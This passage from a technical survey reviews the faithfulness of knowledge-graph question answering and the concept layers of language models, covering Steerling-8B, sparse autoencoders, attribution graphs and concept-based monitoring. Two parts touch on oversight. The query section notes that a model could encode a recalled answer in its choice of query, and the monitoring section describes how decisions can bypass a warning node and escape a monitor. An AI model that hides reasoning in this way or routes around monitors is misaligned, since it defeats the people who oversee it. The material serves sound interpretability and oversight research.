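| QA-GNN | 2.8 million | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| One number per node and edge | 3,000 | 74.5 | 70.3 |
| Edge counts | – | 74.1 | – |

That a counter can match a large encoder is, together with the pruning result, good evidence that these tests don't require a model to represent which concept a node stands for, though it doesn't prove that the large encoder was only counting. The match is also consistent with the scrambling experiment on CommonsenseQA, where changing only the relations was enough to remove the gain.

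On OpenBookQA, accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.4 points for the text-only model and 2.8 for QA-GNN. QA-GNN's three-point advantage is hardly larger than this variation, which is another reason not to conclude much from small gains on that test.

The counter gives every edge a number that people can print, so it is far more transparent than the encoders it replaced. But the result is a tally of connections, which looks less like an argument than a displayed path does. The text score, which comes from an ordinary language model, remains opaque.

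### Learning when the graph helps

Attention learns only from whether the final answer was right, so nothing teaches it which facts deserve weight. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, tried to supply that lesson. They trained one model with the graph and one without, then compared the probabilities that the two gave to each candidate answer:

usefulness for the right answer = p(with graph) − p(without graph)

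usefulness for a wrong answer = p(without graph) − p(with graph)

The graph's usefulness is 0.2 if it raises the probability of the correct answer, "stop", from 0.5 to 0.7, or lowers the probability of a wrong answer, "wave", from 0.3 to 0.1. The researchers labeled the graph "useful" if this score exceeded a chosen threshold. They labeled single nodes and paths in a similar way, for example by removing a path and measuring how the probability changed. Computing these labels requires knowing the correct answer, so another model learned to predict them for new questions and to direct its attention based on its predictions. The method gained up to 2.76 percentage points on CommonsenseQA.

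These labels are a better basis for an explanation than attention weights, because they come from comparing results with and without the graph. But they show only that the graph helped, so a graph that helps because it has more edges for the right answer would also count as useful.

### Language models that look facts up

Current systems use a large language model in place of both encoders. In the simplest arrangement, a program finds facts near the entities in the question, writes them out as text and puts them in the prompt. In agent systems such as Think-on-Graph, the language model also directs the search. Starting from an entity in the question, it picks the most promising relations and neighbors, keeps a few paths, often three, and repeats this until it judges that it has enough facts. In both arrangements, the language model then writes the answer:

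answer = language model(question, facts from the graph)

A language model's weights already encode many of the facts in the knowledge graph from training. The model can therefore recall an answer without using the graph and still present the retrieved path beside it.

Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, measured how often a model's written answer differs from the entity at the end of its best path through the knowledge graph. They ran a Think-on-Graph search with three small language models on questions that each have a single right answer.

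| Language model | Paths kept | Best path ends at the right answer (%) | Written answer is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1 | 28.9 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3 | 15.2 | 30.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1 | 30.3 | 48.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3 | 25.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 54.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3 | 39.3 | 69.3 |

With three paths, Ministral wrote the right answer on at least 24% of all questions even though its best path ended somewhere else. Some of these answers may have come from the other two paths. With a single path, there are no others to draw on, but the gap between the share of right answers and the share of paths ending at the right answer is still 18 points. The right answer may sometimes have appeared earlier on the path. Otherwise, the model must have recalled or guessed it.

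### Giving a language model the wrong graph

Canedo (2026) ran a modern counterpart to the scrambling experiment in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*. Six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions, each with 50 facts that included the path to the answer. In another condition, each question came with the facts for a different question. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how closely the words of each answer match those of the correct answer.

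| Facts in the prompt | Instructed to use only these facts | Allowed to add its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |

(The 0.299 comes from a slightly different prompt, which simply asked for the best answer the model could give. The two columns are also hard to compare with each other, because the instruction changed the format of the answers and the scoring program is sensitive to format.)

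Unlike the older models on OpenBookQA, these models clearly depended on having the right graph. Under the strict instruction, they mostly declined to answer without relevant facts. When they could add their own knowledge, most of their remaining score with the wrong graph came from recall. They scored 0.551 on questions that a model could also answer without a graph, and 0.006 on those it could not. Scores with the wrong facts varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored 0.387, slightly more than its 0.334 with no facts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027.

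Replacing all the facts is a crude test because it removes the right evidence and leaves facts that obviously don't match the question. Changing one fact to contradict what the model learned in training would reveal more. If the graph gives Swansea as the capital of Wales, a model that relies on the graph should answer "Swansea". Canedo didn't run this test, but cites earlier work in which models followed retrieved text over their own knowledge about 60% of the time. In another study he cites, false facts in the graph cut one system's F1 score from 70% to 38%.

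The strict instruction also required the models to list the facts they had used, and about 91% of the listed facts were in the prompt. This check catches invented evidence, but a model could pass it by recalling the answer and then finding a matching fact. Replacing every fact outside the answer path with unrelated material did not change answer accuracy, but it lowered the share of valid citations to 89%.

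Canedo retracted his initial finding that the graph made answers worse on questions that require chaining three or four facts. In that comparison, only the prompts with a graph contained the strict instruction, so the models without a graph could use what they recalled. With the same instruction in both conditions, the graph improved the score by 0.268 on the three-fact questions. The estimate for the four-fact questions was also positive (0.147), but there were only 12 of them, too few to be sure.

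### Removing one piece of the path

A test on a single answer can be more precise. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) answers medical multiple-choice questions using a path from a knowledge graph. It then deletes one node, edge or whole fact from the path at a time and reruns the question. If the answer changes, it depended on the deleted piece.

One question asks how to classify a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped because of a lack of amniotic fluid, caused by missing kidneys. The path ran from underdeveloped lungs through persistent high blood pressure in the lungs to the lack of fluid, and the system chose "an association". Without the blood pressure node, it chose "a sequence". The explanation for the user therefore named high blood pressure in the lungs as the most important condition for answering the question.

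That report is faithful, because the node did affect the answer. But the node made the answer wrong, since doctors call this chain of effects the Potter sequence and the right choice is "a sequence". The result also depends on exactly what the researchers delete. When they removed the whole second fact on the path, the answer went back to "an association".

Deleting a whole fact had the largest effect in 57 of 128 examples from one medical test and 23 of 37 from another. Balanos and colleagues don't report how often no deletion changed the answer, so it's unclear how many answers depended on the graph at all. The method needs about 20 calls to the language model per question, roughly a third as many as a method that deletes words from the retrieved text.

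*When to Trust* (2026) uses a less demanding substitute that leaves the facts in place. It tells the language model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the retrieved context was poor, then asks for a new answer. This can reveal an unstable answer, but it can't establish whether the answer depends on the facts, because they haven't changed.

### Labeling the source of each step

Some developers train the language model to report where each step of its reasoning came from. In *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the model writes out its reasoning and marks each step as taken from the graph or inferred from its own knowledge. It learned to do this from example explanations by a larger language model, which was given the question, some possible paths and the right answer before writing them.

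| Percentage of right answers | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| With the graph | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| With the graph, version without source labels | 88.1 | 68.1 |
| Without the graph | 76.6 | 56.5 |

The graph raises accuracy by about ten percentage points on both sets of questions. But if 87.1% of the WebQSP answers are right with the graph and 76.6% without it, at least 63.7% must be right both ways. On those questions, the model could label a step as coming from the graph even though it would have given the same answer without it. The labels are extra text that the model learned to write, and they don't improve accuracy, since the version without them was slightly more accurate.

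People judged 83% to 86% of the sampled training examples to be sound and factually correct. They checked the content of the steps, but a true step can still have the wrong source label. A program could verify that a labeled fact was in the prompt, but the same fact may also be in the model's weights.

### Running a query instead

A system can avoid this problem by not having the language model produce the final answer. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), the language model chooses a chain of relations, which the system turns into a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs. Database software then runs the query, and the system uses the result as its answer.

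One test question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the athlete Nate Robinson played for. The first part of the query follows the relations from Robinson to eight teams. The second part keeps only teams with that fight song, which leaves the Washington Huskies football team. Two agent systems and a language model without a graph answered "University of Washington", which isn't a team.

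The final step is now:

answer = run(query, graph)

This formula doesn't include the language model's weights, so if someone deletes the fact that links the Huskies to the song, the query returns nothing, whatever the model learned in training. A person can predict this by reading the query and check by rerunning it. If the same path were given to the language model in a prompt, the model could still answer "Washington Huskies" from recall after the fact was deleted.

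The system can't always build a query. If it can't express a condition such as the fight song, the language model filters the candidates using its own knowledge. If it finds no suitable chain, the language model answers directly. Liu and colleagues define a *knowledge-grounded rate* that gives an answer 1 point if it comes entirely from a query, 0.5 if the language model completed it and 0 if the language model produced it alone. The table shows averages on ComplexWebQuestions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model in every system.

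| System | F1 of the answers | Knowledge-grounded rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning, no graph | 35.2 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| Query from a chain of relations | 57.8 | 69.1 |

The rate mixes full and partial use of the graph. A value of 69.1% could mean that 69.1% of the answers came entirely from queries and the rest from the language model, or that 38.2% came entirely from queries and the rest came partly from queries and were completed by the language model. The guarantee covers only answers that come entirely from a query, so it applies to between 38% and 69% of answers. The rate is also based only on which stage of the program produced each answer, and nobody altered the graph to test whether the answers would change.

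Liu and colleagues multiply the rate by F1 to get a combined score for accuracy and faithfulness, but this score doesn't show whether the grounded answers were the right ones. If half of a system's answers are right and half come from queries, the score is 25% whether the queries produced all the right answers or all the wrong ones.

### Who chooses the query

Even with a perfect rate, the language model would still choose the query. It scores each possible relation, determines whether the chain is complete and selects which condition still needs checking. These decisions happen inside an ordinary opaque network, and a wrong one can still lead to the right answer. If asked for the capital of Wales, the language model might choose the relation "largest city". The graph would return Cardiff, which is correct, and the answer would depend entirely on the graph even though the query didn't match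 the question.

A language model can also pass recalled information through its choice of query. Picking one of eight teams takes 3 bits, and a model that already recalls the answer could supply them by choosing a condition that only that team meets. There is no sign that existing systems do this, but the output alone can't rule it out. People are more likely to notice it in a query than in a hidden vector, because the relations in a query have names. They can also test the query on another entity. For example, a query that uses "largest city" to find a country's capital returns Sydney instead of Canberra for Australia.

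Hernandez and colleagues tested how well language models choose a path through a knowledge graph when they can do nothing else. At each step, the model either follows an edge from the current entity or stops, and the entity where it stops is its answer. The researchers counted how many edges they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's path into the one the question describes.

Right answers didn't always come from the right paths. On a small graph of family relations, Ministral reached the right person more often than Gemma (94.1% against 91.1%), but Gemma's paths were closer to the intended ones, at 0.16 edits per question against Ministral's 0.21. On a graph of more than 700,000 facts, the shortest route to each right answer differed from the intended path by 1.67 edits on average, although the intended paths were only about 2.5 edges long. The larger graph therefore has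 many routes that reach a right answer without following the question.

Ministral, the best model on the large graph, was right 89.4% of the time. Its paths averaged 0.36 edits from the intended ones, much closer than the shortest routes were. This suggests that it mostly followed the relations in the question, although it saw the name of the entity at the end of each edge and so could have chosen edges that led to an answer it recalled. OLMo-3, a model of similar size, was right 17.3% of the time and averaged 2.32 edits, even though every step it took was a true fact in the graph.

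## Concept layers and concept graphs inside large language models

Even when every step follows a true fact in a knowledge graph, an ordinary opaque network still chooses the steps. Researchers have therefore tried to bring concepts into the language model itself. Some train named concepts into the model from the start, while others draw a graph of what happens inside a trained model.

### Naming 33,000 concepts

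A short list of concepts may be enough for a narrow task. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes text classifiers that compute their answers from concepts in ordinary language, which a language model often proposes. In the paper's own design, the network starts without a list, learns its own concept units, and shows them at several layers, not just near the output.

A general language model has to handle text about anything, so it needs far more concepts. The company Guide Labs built one called Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company made it. All measurements of Steerling-8B below come from the developer.

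Programs labeled the training text because it had more than a trillion words and word pieces, too many for people to label. A language model wrote tags for 44 million short passages, which gave about 14 million different tags. Another program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The language model then checked whether each group was coherent and named those that passed. After merging near-duplicates, the team had about 33,700 concepts. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts to passages and labeled the whole training set.

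The labels were less accurate when the smaller network assigned them. A language model rated how relevant the concepts were to their passages on a scale from 1 to 5. Concepts taken directly from the tags averaged 3.50, while those assigned by the smaller network averaged 2.94. The team counted a rating of 2 as a success because it meant the concept was at least minimally present. On small samples, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the language model did.

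The team also tested whether the names made sense to people. Nine people saw the words most typical of the passages for each of 100 concepts. They recognized a single concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 concepts. The program's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 or less for names of similar concepts. These results are good evidence that the names fit the labeled passages, but they don't show whether a node in the trained model responds to what its name describes.

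The labels also apply to whole passages, not to single words. During training, the model computes a probability k for each concept at each hidden word that it has to fill in, and combines these:

probability for the passage = 1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × (1 − k₃) × ...

If three hidden words each have a 0.5 probability for a concept, the passage gets 0.875. If one word has 0.99, the passage gets at least 0.99, whatever the other values are. Training therefore checks whether a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not where. Guide Labs reports that the model detects its named concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, but there is less reason to trust the value for a particular word.

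### From concepts to a word

Steerling-8B writes text in blocks of 64 words or word pieces. For each one it has to fill in, its ordinary layers compute an embedding h. An ordinary language model would send h straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The named part is the sum of the 33,700 concept vectors, each multiplied by its concept's probability. The discovered part sums roughly 100,000 concepts in the same way, but these have no labels in training. The remainder is what is left of h after subtracting both parts. Late in training, the team limited the sums to the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones for each word.

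The output layer computes weighted sums, so each part makes a separate contribution to the score of every possible next word. Suppose the text so far is "The light was red, so she", and the two leading candidates get these scores:

| Source | "stopped" | "waited" |
|---|---|---|
| "Traffic rules" (named) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| "Driving" (named) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Past-tense verbs (discovered) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
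| Remainder | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total score | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Madsen and colleagues measure how much the concepts contribute by ignoring plus and minus signs:

concept share = (named + discovered) / (named + discovered + remainder)

This is (2.4 + 1.2) / 4.0 = 0.90 for "stopped" and also 0.90 for "waited". Yet the concepts contribute exactly the same to both words, so the remainder alone puts "stopped" ahead. If these were the only two options, the model would give "stopped" a probability of 69%, compared with 50% without the remainder.

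Steerling-8B's average concept share was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after a second stage and 0.893 after training to follow instructions. These figures combine named and discovered concepts. The developers train the discovered part to reproduce whatever the named concepts leave out of h, so the total share could be high even if the named concepts contributed little.

Guide Labs also removed the remainder from the trained model and found only a small effect on several standard tests. This suggests that the remainder rarely determines the answer on those tests the way it does in the example. But a smaller trial model trained without the remainder did clearly worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with the remainder. Guessing gives 25%, so training without the remainder eliminated nearly half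 of the advantage over guessing, and the developers kept the remainder.

Even a set of 33,700 concepts is therefore incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly argues that image models whose concept lists come from programs still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which implies that their lists leave something out.

### What an exact sum leaves open

The three parts always add up to h because the remainder is defined as the difference, so they would add up even if every concept had a random vector. Madsen and colleagues warn that a dominant remainder would make the breakdown exact but "practically vacuous". Training makes the breakdown informative by rewarding correct concept values and randomly dropping parts of the remainder, so that the model learns to rely on the remainder less.

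The breakdown also covers only the last step. The concept module contains about 4% of the model's weights, and nearly all the rest belong to the ordinary layers that compute h. Any reasoning that leads to the conclusion that the driver should stop may happen entirely in those layers, which then pass the result to the concepts. The developers say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

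The discovered concepts get their names after training. A program finds the words whose scores a concept's vector raises most, and a label is chosen to fit them. One concept's top words include "colour", "favour" and "analyse", so "British English" is a convincing name. Other names fit less well. The top 18 words for "Month Names" include all twelve months but also "Nikon" and "Rated", and the words for "Negation Meets Commerce" include "hasn" and "wasn" alongside "supermarket" and "affordable". These words show how a concept affects the output, but not what activates it.

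The named concepts match their names imperfectly. A language model rated how well the words each concept promotes fit its name, and the final model averaged 3.81 out of 5. A named concept's value may also leak information that its label doesn't contain. In half of the final steps of the main training run, the developers fed the true concept labels to the output layer, which limits leakage, but they phased this out in the second stage. CTL compares the information in a concept's value with the information in its label, but none of the four interpretability measures the developers report does. One of the four, the overlap between the named and discovered parts, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions, so the two parts became harder to tell apart.

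### Accuracy against ordinary models

The table gives average scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Before instruction training (%) | After instruction training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
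| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling-8B competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute in training. That is fair for the first column, but the best models are about 20 points ahead in the second. The comparison models are also old, released between 2023 and early 2025.

The models also differ in data and computing, so these scores can't show how much the concepts reduce performance. For a cleaner test, the team trained pairs of much smaller models, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as scale increases. If that holds for larger models, the concepts explain little of the gap in the table.

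### Changing a concept in a language model

Because the output layer only adds, a person can predict exactly how changing one concept affects the current word's scores. In the example, setting "traffic rules" to 0 lowers the scores of "stopped" and "waited" by 1.8 each. "Stopped" keeps the same lead, so the explanation's largest entry had no effect on the choice between the two words.

To change a longer text, the developers use a different method. They add the concept's vector to the embeddings in the ordinary layers, before the concept module. They tested this on 72 concepts, and a language model rated each result from 0 to 2:

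| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the vector, after the second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding the vector made the concept appear more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. At first, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. The second stage therefore included training that rewarded the model for activating an added concept and using words typical of it. The second stage's better scores show that people can control the model more reliably, but are weaker evidence that the model relied on these concepts when nobody was steering it.

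Users also can't always predict from a concept's name what changing the concept will do. In one demonstration by Guide Labs, the model described a computer scientist as a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral, although the name doesn't refer to gender.

The company also reports that it reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29% on a set of dangerous requests. It did this partly by suppressing concepts and partly by copying in the whole pattern of concept values from the sentence "I cannot help with that". Copying in that pattern can prevent a harmful answer without revealing which concept would have led to it.

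### Finding features after training

Most language models have no built-in concept module, so researchers look for concepts in the numbers that the model computes. Since a single neuron may contribute to several features, they often use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activity at one point as a sum:

activity = (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + ... + error

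The autoencoder has more features than there are numbers in the activity. Its training loss penalizes both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once, so only a few are active for any input.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, (3.6, 0.9). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) can describe it as:

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + error = (3.6, 0.8) + (0, 0.1)

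Another autoencoder, with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), can describe the same activity as 3.6 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1), with no error. Both autoencoders use two features, but their second features differ, and a small error doesn't show which one the model uses.

In practice, autoencoders with different random starting values have learned different sets of features from the same model, according to research cited by Guide Labs. In 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions whose features were partly fixed at random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behavior, while the trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, trained autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features.

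Guide Labs uses such results to promote its own approach, but other researchers produced them. These results cast doubt on the usual scores as much as on the autoencoders. If partly random features can get nearly the same score, a high score is poor evidence that a feature is part of the model's own computation.

### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in the model, but not how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced *attribution graphs* to show these connections for a single prompt. They train a substitute for some of the model's layers, which computes the layers' outputs from a small number of active features. These features become the nodes of the graph, and their estimated contributions to each other become the edges. *Error nodes* add back whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.

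One of their examples asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains features for Texas on the way from "Dallas" to "Austin", as well as a more direct path. A simplified version, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Node | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4.0 | "Dallas" 3.0, "state" 0.4, error 0.6 |
| "Name a capital" | 2.0 | "capital" 1.8, error 0.2 |
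| Score for "Austin" | 5.0 | "Texas" 2.5, "name a capital" 1.0, "Dallas" directly 0.5, error 1.0 |

The graph leaves about 30% of the score unexplained, or 1.475 of the 5.0 points. An error node contributes 1.0 point directly at the last step. The "Texas" node is 15% error (0.6 of 4.0), which accounts for 0.375 of the 2.5 points it contributes. "Name a capital" is 10% error, which accounts for another 0.1. Counting only the error node at the last step would put the unexplained share at 20%.

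The unexplained share grows with the length of the path. If error makes up 10% of every node's value, only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the final value can be traced back to the input through a path of ten nodes. The rest comes from error nodes, which nobody can trace further because they have no name and no incoming edges.

An attribution graph also leaves out how the model computes its attention weights, which determine which earlier words contribute to the current one. The graph takes these weights as given for the prompt, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there.

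### Testing the graph against the model

With the error nodes included, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on the prompt in question. This is true by construction, as with the remainder in Steerling-8B. When Anthropic's researchers ran a more demanding test on an 18-layer research model by leaving the error nodes out, their best substitute predicted the same next word as the model on about half of a varied set of prompts.

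Even a substitute with no errors can take different steps from the model, because its features may contribute to several later layers at once. Suppose the real model recognizes Texas in an early layer and uses this in a later layer to find Austin. In the substitute, one feature for "Dallas" could supply both layers' outputs directly. Every layer would then have the right output and every error node would be 0, but the graph would show no step from Texas to Austin.

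Researchers can check a step by changing activity inside the real model. For the Dallas prompt, Anthropic's team replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state to find the capital. It confirms one important step, but not every edge in the graph or the exact size of each edge's contribution.

The method also fails on many prompts. The team reported getting satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said the cases they published were successes. Someone who needs an explanation for a particular answer may therefore not get a useful graph.

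Steerling-8B's concepts are part of the model that produces the answer, but they describe only the last step of its computation. An attribution graph follows the computation from the input to the answer, but its features belong to a substitute model, so researchers have to test whether the original model takes the same steps.

### Matching features to existing knowledge graphs

A person or a language model still has to interpret a feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most and suggesting a name. A knowledge graph could make this less subjective, because its properties and relations are already defined.

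Concept names are easy to match to the names in an existing classification. Madsen and colleagues placed their concepts in the Library of Congress book classification, covering about 2,600 of its 6,517 categories. This helps people find a concept and shows which subjects the list covers. But the model doesn't use the categories when it computes an answer, and placing a concept under "Algebra" doesn't test what activates it. *Gated Concept Adapters* mentions other methods that use a formal system of concepts to choose a model's concept layer in advance. The nodes in these layers have defined names from the start, but each node's grounding still needs testing.

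d'Aquin and Klochko, in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning Interpretations*, match a feature's behavior instead of its name. This is a small, working version of the dictionary that Byrnes had imagined between a network and Cyc. One of their examples is a small language model that reads painters' biographies and predicts whether a major museum shows their work. Each painter also has an entry in DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia.

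For each feature, a program selects the biographies that activate it most and least, then collects facts about those painters from the graph. It trains a shallow decision tree, a short series of questions about these facts, to tell the two groups apart. The tree's accuracy measures how well the graph describes the feature, and its questions give an approximate definition. The researchers applied the same method to a network that predicts the energy of materials. Some of its features closely matched physical properties in a specialized knowledge graph, and the results varied between layers.

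Suppose a tree that tests only whether the painter was born in France sorts 90 of 100 biographies correctly. This supports naming the feature "French painter", but the feature might instead respond to French place names, which are common in these biographies. Testing it on the biography of a French painter who spent her career in New York would help distinguish the two. The 100 biographies are also the extreme cases. If there are 1,000 in total, the result doesn't cover the 900 in between, where the feature may respond to something else.

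Gaps in the knowledge graph can also distort the definition. The program drops properties that are missing for more than half of the painters and replaces the other missing values with 0. A tree might therefore separate well-documented painters from obscure ones while appearing to use a fact about their lives. The risk is serious in this example because painters in major museums probably have more complete entries.

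Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because the feature may have no clear meaning or may have one that the graph doesn't contain. For instance, a feature for British spelling could be consistent and still match nothing in a graph of facts about painters.

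## What people can detect by watching the concepts

Most people who rely on a concept model will never edit it. A fleet manager who supervises a thousand cars, for example, has to judge from the concept values and the cars' decisions whether something has gone wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

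### Concepts that cause the answer and concepts that accompany it

Suppose the driving system also computes two concepts, "cars waiting" and "daytime", but its rule still uses only "red light" and "pedestrian". The manager notes how often the cars stop when each concept is on or off. The last column shows what would happen if an operator switched the concept off by hand. The numbers are invented and assume that pedestrians are as common at red lights as elsewhere.

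| Concept | Cars stop when it is on | Cars stop when it is off | Cars stop after an operator switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Cars waiting | 80% | 15% | 80% |
| Daytime | 30% | 30% | 30% |

"Red light" causes the stops. "Cars waiting" coincides with them because cars queue at red lights, but it doesn't cause them. The encoder computes "daytime", but nothing uses it. The manager can tell from the two middle columns that "daytime" doesn't predict stopping, but those columns make "cars waiting" look like a slightly weaker reason to stop than "red light". Only the last column, which requires an intervention, shows that "cars waiting" isn't a reason at all.

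A concept that accompanies the answer without causing it can still be a good warning sign, just as smoke is a sign of fire. But the connection may fail in new conditions. For example, a manager who relied on "cars waiting" to predict when the cars would stop would be wrong on an empty road at night, where they stop at red lights even though no other cars are waiting.

The difference also matters if developers train the system to keep a concept off. Switching off a concept that causes the answer changes the answer, but if the concept only accompanies the answer, training can switch it off without changing the system's behavior.

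### A warning node with a bypass

Suppose the system has a warning node, "risky maneuver", and the manager reviews every decision for which it is active. Over a year, the fleet makes 1,000 bad decisions. In 700 of them, the computation passes through the warning node, which is active 95% of the time. The other 300 take a bypass from the camera image to the decision, and the node stays inactive. The monitor catches:

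700 × 0.95 + 300 × 0 = 665

That is 66.5% of the bad decisions. In general, if b is the share that takes the bypass, s the share caught on the main path and t the share caught on the bypass:

share caught = (1 − b) × s + b × t

Making the node perfect on the main path would catch only 35 more bad decisions, while catching 95% of the bad decisions on the bypass would add 285.

The developers might never notice the problem. If they test the monitor on staged maneuvers like the ones they used to train the node, these may all pass through the node. Then b is 0 and the monitor scores 95%. A larger test of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. Testing only on decisions the node had flagged would be even worse, because the score would always be 100%. To find the cases that bypass the node, the developers need a source that doesn't depend on it, such as collision reports.

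The wrong test result also makes the manager underestimate how many bad decisions she is missing. She has confirmed 665 and believes that the node catches 95%, so she calculates that there were 665 / 0.95 = 700 in total and that 35 escaped, when 335 actually did.

An active warning can be wrong too. If the fleet also made 99,000 good decisions and the node was active in 2% of them, the manager would have to review 1,980 false alarms, and only about a quarter of all warnings would be correct.

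### Gender bias without gender concepts

An auditor may also want to check that a particular factor had no influence on a decision. In principle, a concept layer can help by leaving that factor out. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested whether this keeps gender from influencing image classification.

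The models had to identify which of 200 activities, such as frying or pedaling, a photograph showed. The 20,792 photographs contained almost as many women as men, but on average, 61.5% of the photographs of an activity showed the more common gender for that activity. GPT-3 generated nearly 2,000 concepts, most of them objects or places, such as "kettle", "beach" and "whiteboard". CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and phrases together, scored how well each concept matched a photograph. A layer then used weighted sums of these scores to predict the activity.

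To measure bias, the researchers tested how accurately a program could guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicted, without seeing the photograph. The program can do this to some extent even from the true activities, because the data are unbalanced. The researchers therefore randomly corrupted the true activities until these were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, then subtracted the program's accuracy on the corrupted activities from its accuracy on the predictions. The difference, called *bias amplification*, is the bias that the model's errors add.

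The concept model had a bias amplification of 8.19% and an accuracy of 41.51%, compared with 8.68% and 44.10% for an ordinary network built on the same picture embeddings. Its bias amplification was therefore still 94% as high, even though most of the concepts have nothing to do with gender. An auditor who read the list of concepts would have had little reason to expect this.

Such information can be spread across many weak concepts, as it was for one photograph of someone frying food. The concepts that contributed most to the model's correct answer were sensible, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But 332 concepts contributed something, and the weakest 307 together had about as much effect as the strongest eight. Keeping only the top 25 changed the model's answer to "cooking". Someone who read only those 25 would have seen a plausible explanation for the correct answer, even though those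 concepts alone don't produce it.

To fix this by deleting the concepts that reveal gender, people would need more than the concepts' names. Tong and colleagues looked for these concepts by training the concept layer to predict gender instead of the activity. The strongest signs of a man included "a necktie" but also "clay" and "a mat", while those of a woman included "a blouse" but also "a goal" and "a mixer".

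They also had a language model rate the concepts and removed the 46 it considered most biased. Retraining the model without those concepts made it no fairer. The researchers suspect that it had learned to pass on gender through the remaining concepts. Setting the biased concepts to zero without retraining lowered bias amplification by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points and reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points.

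Two other remedies worked better. One keeps only the strongest concept values for each photograph and sets the rest to zero. The other, adversarial debiasing, trains the model against a second program that learns to predict the person's gender from the model's output.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bias amplification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.10 | 8.68 |
| Ordinary network, adversarial debiasing | 42.83 | 7.21 |
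| Concepts | 41.51 | 8.19 |
| Concepts, adversarial debiasing | 40.06 | 6.87 |
| Strongest concepts only | 43.35 | 7.84 |
| Strongest concepts only, adversarial debiasing | 42.69 | 6.29 |

The best combination reduced bias amplification by 28% compared with the ordinary network. But adversarial debiasing of the ordinary network, without concepts, achieves about three fifths of that reduction. Adversarial debiasing works by measuring gender in the output, not by having people read the concepts, and it requires photographs with gender labels.

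### How many concepts a person can use

The 332 concepts behind one answer are far more than people can use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues concluded from studies with people that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts. Methods at the time used hundreds or thousands.

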